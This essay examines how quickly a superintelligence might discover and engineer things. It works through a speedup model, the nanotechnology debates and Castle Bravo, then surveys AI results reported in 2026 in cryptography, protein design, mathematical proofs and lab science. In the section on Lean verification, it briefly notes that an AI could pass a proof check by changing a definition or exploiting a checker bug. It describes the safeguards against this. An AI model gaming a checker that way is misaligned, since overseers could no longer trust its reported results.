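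No theory would have predicted Cas9, because it is an accident of bacterial evolution. Someone had to find it in a bacterium or in a database of bacterial DNA. High-temperature superconductors are an intermediate case. Their behavior presumably follows from the known laws of quantum mechanics, but nobody could do the calculation when they were discovered in 1986.

Designs vary just as widely. An engineer can work out the shape of an antenna from Maxwell's equations and expect it to work almost at once. BASF's chemists had no such theory for their ammonia catalyst and ran about 20,000 tests. With rough guesses for $f$ and $k$, and thinking 100 times faster, the model gives:

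| Type of project | Time spent thinking | Reduction in trials | Speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery that existing theory implies | 80% | 10 times | 36 |
| Discovery that no theory implies | 50% | 1.5 times | 3 |
| Design with well-understood physics | 70% | 10 times | 27 |
| Design with poorly understood materials | 40% | 3 times | 5 |

The inputs are only illustrative, but the rows differ much more by whether theory works than by whether the task is discovery or design. A superintelligence might therefore gain most from whatever people could calculate but haven't, whether or not that counts as new science.

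*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that a superintelligence would still have to wait for experiments and that most of its hypotheses would fail. The first claim is hard to dispute, but the second is more doubtful because a better theorist should need fewer attempts.

The model is also limited as a way to compare the positions, because it takes a project as given, while a superintelligence could choose projects that need few trials. If there are a hundred ways to get cheap energy or a powerful weapon, the average number of trials matters less than the number needed for the easiest one.

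### Molecular nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is a hard test for the engineering view, because engineers have had detailed designs since 1992 and still can't build them. Drexler proposed machines that put molecules exactly where needed, one reaction at a time. One of his designs is a planetary gear of about 3,500 atoms. He calculated that tiny factories with enough such parts could copy themselves in about an hour.

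There is a good argument that something like this is possible. Ribosomes, the parts of cells that make proteins, already build complicated machines by following instructions. They use weak materials, because fairly weak forces hold a folded protein in shape. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* that evolution is also a poor way to design machines, because every step has to be useful in itself. A molecular arm that works only when complete would almost never evolve, even if an engineer could design it quite easily.

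The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He argued in 2001 that a machine's fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to all fit around the reaction, and that atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that enzymes and ribosomes carry out reactions without fingers. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and can't make materials such as steel or silicon. The physicist Richard Jones has since argued that strong forces between surfaces and constant jostling from heat would make rigid machines a bad choice at this scale.

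None of these objections breaks a law of physics, and clever design might get around all of them. But it is hard to find out by calculation. The cost of one standard method for accurate chemistry grows with about the seventh power of the size of the system, so going from 10 atoms to 3,500 multiplies it by

$$350^7 \approx 6 \times 10^{17}$$

Designers can use approximations that take less computation, and they can choose structures that are easy to simulate. Someone would still eventually have to check the approximations against real parts.

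Yudkowsky and Soares admit that early superhuman AIs might not be able to build every possible device. Their best guess is that nanotechnology is mostly a cognitive challenge and that the testing phase needn't be long, but they don't estimate how many tests it would take. Project Hindsight gives reason to doubt their guess. It found that most of the new knowledge behind the second Minuteman missile came after engineering development had begun, even though missile engineers had far more experience to draw on than nanotechnologists do.

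The 34 years since *Nanosystems* don't prove the critics right, because governments put very little money into Drexler's approach, and Tsiolkovsky's idea took 41 years. Drexler now favours starting with proteins. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he argues that deep learning has made it possible to engineer them, and that they could lead to more general molecular machines. If he is right that progress was blocked until then, his 1992 calculations were not enough to start it. The deep learning models also learned from protein structures that biologists had spent decades measuring.

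### Castle Bravo

Engineers can build a device using known physics and still be surprised by what it does. In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, on Bikini Atoll. The physicist Michael Nielsen recounts in *Which Future?* (2026) that the designers expected 6 megatons and got 15. The extra 9 megatons were about 600 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation and killed some of them.

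The fuel contained two kinds of lithium. When lithium-6 absorbs a neutron, it produces tritium, which then takes part in fusion. The designers expected lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium, to do almost nothing. But fast neutrons from the fusion reaction split it too:

$$^{7}\text{Li} + n \rightarrow {}^{3}\text{H} + {}^{4}\text{He} + n$$

This makes tritium and also gives back a neutron, which can go on to cause another reaction.

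The designers had the right theory of nuclear reactions but misjudged one reaction rate, so the mistake had little to do with new science. Some of the best physicists in the country missed it. A better mind might have noticed how much depended on lithium-7 and asked for a small laboratory experiment before the huge test, but it would still have needed that experiment.

Nielsen compares this with a calculation that physicists got right. In 1946 they concluded that a thermonuclear explosion could not ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. They only needed to know whether a fire would lose energy faster than it produced it, so they could use pessimistic reaction rates and still get a clear answer. Exploratory engineering is much better at answering questions like theirs, where a bound is enough, than at producing the accurate number that the designers of Castle Bravo needed.

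Castle Bravo counts against the engineering view mainly if the engineer needs to control the consequences. The bomb's unexpectedly large yield was disastrous for that purpose, but a bonus for someone who only wanted a large explosion. The test also doesn't show how often such errors happen. People remember it because the prediction failed, just as Epoch AI picked predictions that succeeded.

### Which historical rates would still apply

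The historical rates depend on facts about nature, on what people knew at the time, and on how inventors work. The facts about nature would apply to any mind. A superintelligence couldn't get more energy out of TNT than its chemical bonds contain, and it would have to wait for cells to divide.

There is far more published science now than when people made most of the inventions in the count, and it includes results that nobody has followed up because the two relevant specialists never met. A superintelligence's first inventions might therefore rely on new science less often than ours did. The share that relies on new science could rise once the superintelligence had used up the best existing results, or sooner if it made discoveries very quickly.

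The findings about inventors' interests and incentives are the least likely to apply to a superintelligence. Penicillin lay idle for ten years largely because researchers had lost interest in antibacterial drugs, and the companies in Mansfield's study expected delays of nine years partly because they had little reason to do the research themselves. But removing such delays might not shorten the typical lag by much. Brian Potter judges that most inventions could not have come much earlier, usually because some component or material was missing.

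Yudkowsky and Soares could object that all these rates come from people of roughly similar ability, so applying them to a superintelligence is like predicting human technology from the tools of chimpanzees. That is a fair objection to using 32% as a forecast, but it is weaker against the evidence on experiments, because many of the delays came from facts nobody could have deduced at the time.

The histories of penicillin and the transistor suggest that large, well-funded teams help most when the problem is already clear. Such teams are the closest thing we have to a test of what a superintelligence would add. But more people aren't the same as a better mind, which might have thought of minority carriers without the failed experiment that led Bell's physicists to them.

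A superintelligence would have been less likely to foresee what hydrogen did to Carl Bosch's first ammonia reactors. Unless it already had data on how steel behaves in hot hydrogen at high pressure, it would have had to fill a steel tube with the gas and wait, though it might have examined the steel after 10 hours instead of 80.

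## What AI has discovered and engineered so far

No AI system of 2026 meets the definition of superintelligence, but several have produced results that specialists had wanted for decades. These results are of four kinds:

- running known methods better, for example by moving existing software to faster chips
- designing things from known science, such as a protein that sticks to a chosen target
- proving new mathematics
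- finding new facts about the physical or living world

Only the last two kinds can supply new science for an invention to use.

### Two results in cryptography

RSA, an encryption system from 1977, works because multiplying two large primes is easy while recovering them from the product is very hard. Cryptographers measure this difficulty by factoring a published series of challenge numbers. In 2020 a team factored an 829-bit number with free software, according to UC San Diego's *New record set for cryptographic challenge*. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) puts the work at roughly 2,700 core-years, or one processor core running for 2,700 years.

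That record stood for six years and was then broken twice in 16 days. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, factored an 862-bit number. On 19 September Stephen Weis, of Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to factor an 896-bit number. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) contains little more than the two primes, which are enough to check the result.

*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that in both cases coding agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics chips, and the software then ran on idle machines. The agents' role is less certain for Lu's number. Scientific American reported early on that he had seemingly used no AI, but mentioned conflicting reports from Devin, Cognition's agent.

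The method itself, the number field sieve, dates from around 1990. The work needed to factor a number $N$ grows roughly as

$$\exp\left(1.92\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln \ln N)^{2/3}\right)$$

| Size of number (bits) | Work compared with the 2020 record |
| --- | --- |
| 862 | 2.6 times |
| 896 | 7 times |
| 1,024 | 200 times |
| 2,048 | 230 billion times |

So the agents helped people do about seven times as much work as in 2020 without any new mathematics. *Is RSA broken?* (2026) also attributes the records to faster engineering. Chips had improved a lot in six years, and the main task left was to rewrite the software for them. The cash prizes for these numbers ended in 2007, so few programmers had much reason to do it.

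The practical effect is small but immediate. Websites dropped 1,024-bit keys over a decade ago and now use at least 2,048 bits (McPherrin, 2026, *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*). But some old equipment still relies on the shorter keys, and Weis thinks many organisations with large numbers of graphics chips could now break them. In November, Google DeepMind's agents and human cryptographers made attacks on 1,024-bit keys even cheaper, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

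The other result concerns the systems that will replace RSA. A large quantum computer, which nobody has built yet, could break RSA at any practical key size. The main alternatives use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. As far as anyone knows, finding the grid point nearest to a given position is very hard even for a quantum computer. The US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, whose repeating pattern makes these systems more efficient but might help an attacker.

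On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this pattern. Unreleased Claude models found it, according to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026). For some structured-lattice problems of size $n$, the number of steps grows roughly as $n$ to a multiple of $\log n$. That is eventually far slower than exponential growth, but "eventually" matters a great deal. Suppose an old attack takes $2^n$ steps and a new one takes $n^{20\log_2 n}$:

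| $n$ | Old attack | New attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | $2^{256}$ steps | $2^{1{,}280}$ steps |
| 1,024 | $2^{1{,}024}$ steps | $2^{2{,}000}$ steps |
| 16,384 | $2^{16{,}384}$ steps | $2^{3{,}920}$ steps |

The 20 is made up, but the standards are in much the same position as the top row. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep $n$ at 256 and get more security by adding components. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, says that the attack would need far more than $2^{1{,}000}$ quantum operations against the smallest versions. Older attacks need much less computation, and even they are impractical.

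So the new algorithm can't break anything in use, while the old method produced actual factors. But the new one might matter more. Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage all support ML-KEM (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*), and CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon. It is unclear whether an improved version would make the standards any easier to break.

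For now the discovery mostly affects people's plans. Ryan advises anyone already using the standards to do nothing, because rushing to change keys risks mistakes. CIRG wants the move away from RSA to continue. It also wants each application to use the highest security level it can support, and it wants more alternatives based on different mathematics. Anthropic's other findings strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but give an attacker less to exploit.

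### Designing proteins and antibiotics

In November 2026, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, OpenAI described using general-purpose models to design proteins that bind to chosen targets, a task usually done by specialised biology models. The GPT-6 models reasoned and wrote code, though specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. In laboratory tests, about 11% of the designs bound their targets, and there was evidence of binding for all five.

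The laboratory's main contribution was to find out which 11%. If each design has an independent 11% chance of working, the chance that at least one of $m$ designs works is

$$1 - 0.89^m$$

The chance that at least one design works is 69% for 10 designs and 90% for 20. A laboratory can test 20 proteins fairly easily, so a method that fails nine times out of ten can still be useful. But designs for the same target tend to succeed or fail together, so a hard target might need many more.

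Specialised AI tools have achieved hit rates higher than 11%. In 2023 David Baker's group at the University of Washington reported 19% across five targets with RFdiffusion, and in 2025 Martin Pacesa and colleagues averaged 46% with BindCraft. Rates from different studies aren't directly comparable, because some targets are much easier than others. The new part of OpenAI's work seems to be that a general-purpose model could do most of the design.

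Besides binding to its target, a drug has to be safe, survive in the body and affect the disease. Aarti Krishnan, James Collins and colleagues at MIT got somewhat further with antibiotics in 2025. They used generative AI to propose new molecules and had 24 of them made. Seven killed bacteria selectively. In mice, one of those seven reduced gonorrhoea infections and another reduced infections with the antibiotic-resistant bacterium MRSA.

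All of these designs rely on known chemistry and on protein structures that people had already measured. They are strong evidence that AI can search a large space of designs well, but the new molecules are still recombinations of familiar parts.

### Proofs of VP ≠ VNP and the Riemann hypothesis

The determinant of a two-by-two matrix with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$ is $ad - bc$, and its permanent is $ad + bc$. For larger matrices the formulas still differ only in their signs, yet computers can compute the determinant quickly, while the best known method for the permanent takes about $2^n$ steps for a matrix with $n$ rows. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that no method using only addition and multiplication could compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of $n$, a conjecture known as VP ≠ VNP.

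Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs of it on 23 November 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, compares the two. Anthropic's gives the stronger bound, which with the constants left out is

$$e^{(\ln n)^{4/3}} = n^{(\ln n)^{1/3}}$$

The exponent on the right grows without limit, so the expression eventually exceeds any fixed power of $n$. But the exponent grows very slowly. It reaches 2 only when the matrix has about 3,000 rows, and just reading the entries of that matrix takes $n^2$ steps. The proof settled a question that had been open for more than 40 years, but it doesn't show how much computation a permanent takes in practice.

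Aaronson thinks the two proofs use similar techniques. Both seem to compress the problem and then finish with diagonalization, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". Neither uses the large research programme mathematicians had built to attack this question. A proof can evidently be both new science and a recombination of old methods.

He also describes a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The human researchers say that an OpenAI model generated the main ideas entirely, and that they verified and simplified them. The best previous algorithm was slower by a factor that stays below 5 for any network that could physically exist. Removing this factor had been a famous open problem, but doing so will hardly speed up any real program.

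The Riemann hypothesis says, roughly, that the primes are spread out about as evenly as they could be. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a letter in which Alpöge describes his collaboration with Claude. Alpöge saw how to combine two ideas from a simpler problem and guided Claude to a similar setting for the primes. Near the end, Claude "far outpaced" him. The work started from a related result by OpenAI's AI, announced on 6 October, and Alpöge's timeline ends six weeks later, on 16 November.

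Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone, because an exceptional mathematician guided it for months. He may be right about this proof, but it would be a mistake to extend his argument to AI mathematics in general. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Quanta Magazine contrasted the proof with OpenAI's October release of 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt.

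Marcus also doubts that the proof is useful. He has a point in the short run, since programmers could already use algorithms that were only known to be reliable if the hypothesis was true, and proving the hypothesis doesn't make them faster. Whether the proof will be useful over longer periods is very hard to predict. RSA, for example, uses a theorem that Leonhard Euler published in 1763, 214 years before anyone used it for encryption.

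Researchers found a use for one AI theorem much sooner. OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that certain logic puzzles take exponentially many steps to solve. CIRG mentions that researchers have already used the refutation in new attacks on structured lattices. These attacks run on ordinary computers and are only slightly faster than exponential, but they show how short the lag between a discovery and its use can be when both are mathematics.

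### Discovery is fast when checking needs no experiment

The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified Alpöge's proof within about a day. They explain in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they checked four things:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had vetted this statement before the proof existed.
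2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The code proves that statement and not a slightly different one.
4. Several independent programs accept the proof, which guards against a bug in Lean itself.

The third and fourth steps matter because an AI could otherwise pass the check by changing a definition or exploiting a bug. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists 175,187 modules, and one independent program checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. By comparison, penicillin researchers had to wait overnight to see whether eight mice would live, and the result told them little about people.

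In the speedup model, almost all the work of a proof is thinking. Each trial takes only some computing time, so a model can try thousands of wrong approaches without using up lab materials. Quick checking also helps with training, because developers can train a model on any task that a computer can score. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the same methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test".

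The speed also surprised forecasters. According to Mowshowitz, forecasts on the site Metaculus put the resolution of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s as recently as July, and in 2035 just before the announcement.

Checking a proof is much easier than understanding it. Written versions of Alpöge's argument ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Torres reports that Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. The proof works, but nobody can yet explain it well, which is also true of the neural networks that helped to produce it.

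A written explanation can also fail to match the proof a computer has checked. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) describes how, in September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and set it out fully in Lean. Torres summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that this Lean proof doesn't match the written one. The theorem still holds, but a mathematician who reads the written version could learn the wrong argument.

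### New facts about the physical and living world

Experiments are harder to speed up. The table lists some of the better-documented cases in which AI chose what to test or was credited with an empirical discovery.

| System | What it found | Who did the experiments | How long it took |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A-Lab, Berkeley (2023) | 41 reportedly new inorganic compounds | Robots | 17 days |
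| AI co-scientist, Google (2025) | How some pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species | People, who already had the answer | 2 days, against about 10 years for the people |
| Robin, FutureHouse (2025) | A glaucoma drug that helps retinal cells clear debris | People | About 2.5 months |
| Insilico Medicine's drug-discovery system (2025) | A protein to block in a fatal lung disease, and a drug that blocks it | People, including hospital staff | About 6 years |
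| GPT-5 with Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) | A cheaper recipe for making proteins without living cells | Robots | 6 rounds |

Google's result was the least new, although it sounds the most dramatic. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent about a decade working out how some pieces of DNA move between bacterial species, and hadn't yet published the answer. The system suggested the same answer in two days. Penadés later said that the pieces were already in print and that the system had put them together. This resembles Ida Noddack's neglected suggestion about fission, and it supports the idea that the existing literature contains discoveries nobody has noticed. But the system produced only a hypothesis, and Penadés's team had spent much of the decade on experiments that showed it was true.

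Robin, built by the non-profit FutureHouse, went through more of the research process:

1. It read papers on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and suggested helping retinal cells to clear away debris.
2. It proposed drugs that might do this, and people tested them on cells.
3. It analysed the results and suggested a follow-up experiment to find out how the best drug worked.
4. It used those results to propose more drugs, and ripasudil did best.

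Japan had already approved ripasudil for glaucoma, so the new finding was its effect on these cells. Nobody had shown that it helps patients with macular degeneration. The project took about two and a half months, which is quick for biology, but people still handled the cells.

The A-Lab, which used robots to make materials, reported producing 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. In 2024 Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues argued that it had found no new materials. They thought the software had misread its X-ray measurements, and that about two-thirds of the successes were probably disordered versions of known compounds. If they are right, the lab ran its experiments quickly but misinterpreted the results. A proof checker would catch a mistake like this in mathematics, but there is no comparable check for a new crystal.

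GPT-5's work with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks is easier to believe because the goal was measurable. The model chose mixtures, robots tested more than 36,000 of them, and the cost of making a protein fell by about 40%. The work produced new measurements of how known ingredients behave together, which is closer to improving a known method than to discovering a phenomenon.

The strongest medical case is probably rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to pick a protein called TNIK as the target and to design a molecule that blocks it. In a trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The company started the project around 2019, so it took years to get this far, and the trial was too small to show that the drug works.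 Still, rentosertib has gone further than most AI discoveries in biology, which never reach patients.

These systems are all weaker than the best models of late 2026, so they are better evidence about how long experiments take than about what the newest models can discover. A better model might have chosen the right drug first, but the trial would still have needed time to recruit patients and 12 weeks to treat them.

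### How publicity and easy checking affect the picture

Improving how known methods run is almost certainly the most common kind of result, although nobody keeps a count. Coding agents do it every day, but an improvement such as making a program run 20% faster is seldom announced. Google did announce one in May 2025. Its AlphaEvolve system had found a better rule for assigning jobs to the company's computers, and Google had already been using the rule for over a year. Google says the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing capacity.

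These improvements and one large project in biology also seem to have had the most direct practical effects. In 2022 Google DeepMind published AlphaFold's predicted structures for about 200 million proteins, and biologists now use them routinely. AlphaFold falls between two of the kinds because it produces new facts about the living world, but by calculation, after learning from well over 100,000 structures that people had measured in laboratories.

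A count of announcements would look very different, because mathematics would dominate it. OpenAI's October release alone contained 377 results. Famous problems attract journalists, and a company that sells AI models has a reason to publicise a proof that nobody can dispute.

Even without publicity, the record of AI discoveries would favor fields where results are easy to check. Suppose AI systems made 100 important discoveries in mathematics and 100 in medicine during the autumn of 2026. By December, people could have confirmed most of the theorems but hardly any of the treatments. So the lack of AI-discovered medicines on the market is very weak evidence about what the latest models can do. It would be stronger evidence of their limits if laboratories that can test a prediction in a few weeks had still confirmed few AI discoveries after a year or two.

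Failed attempts are harder to find than successes. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many problems their models attempted, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate from the 377 results. CIRG has asked the companies to report which cryptographic systems their models failed to break and how much effort they put into each. Similar reports would be useful in every other field.

Secrecy has the opposite effect. Anthropic showed its lattice results to cryptographers two weeks before publishing them, and Alpöge wrote that the timing of his announcement was subject to a constraint he had discussed with the company's leaders. Both results eventually became public, but a company that found a much better battery material or a profitable manufacturing method would have less reason to publish, and it might not mention that an AI had found it.
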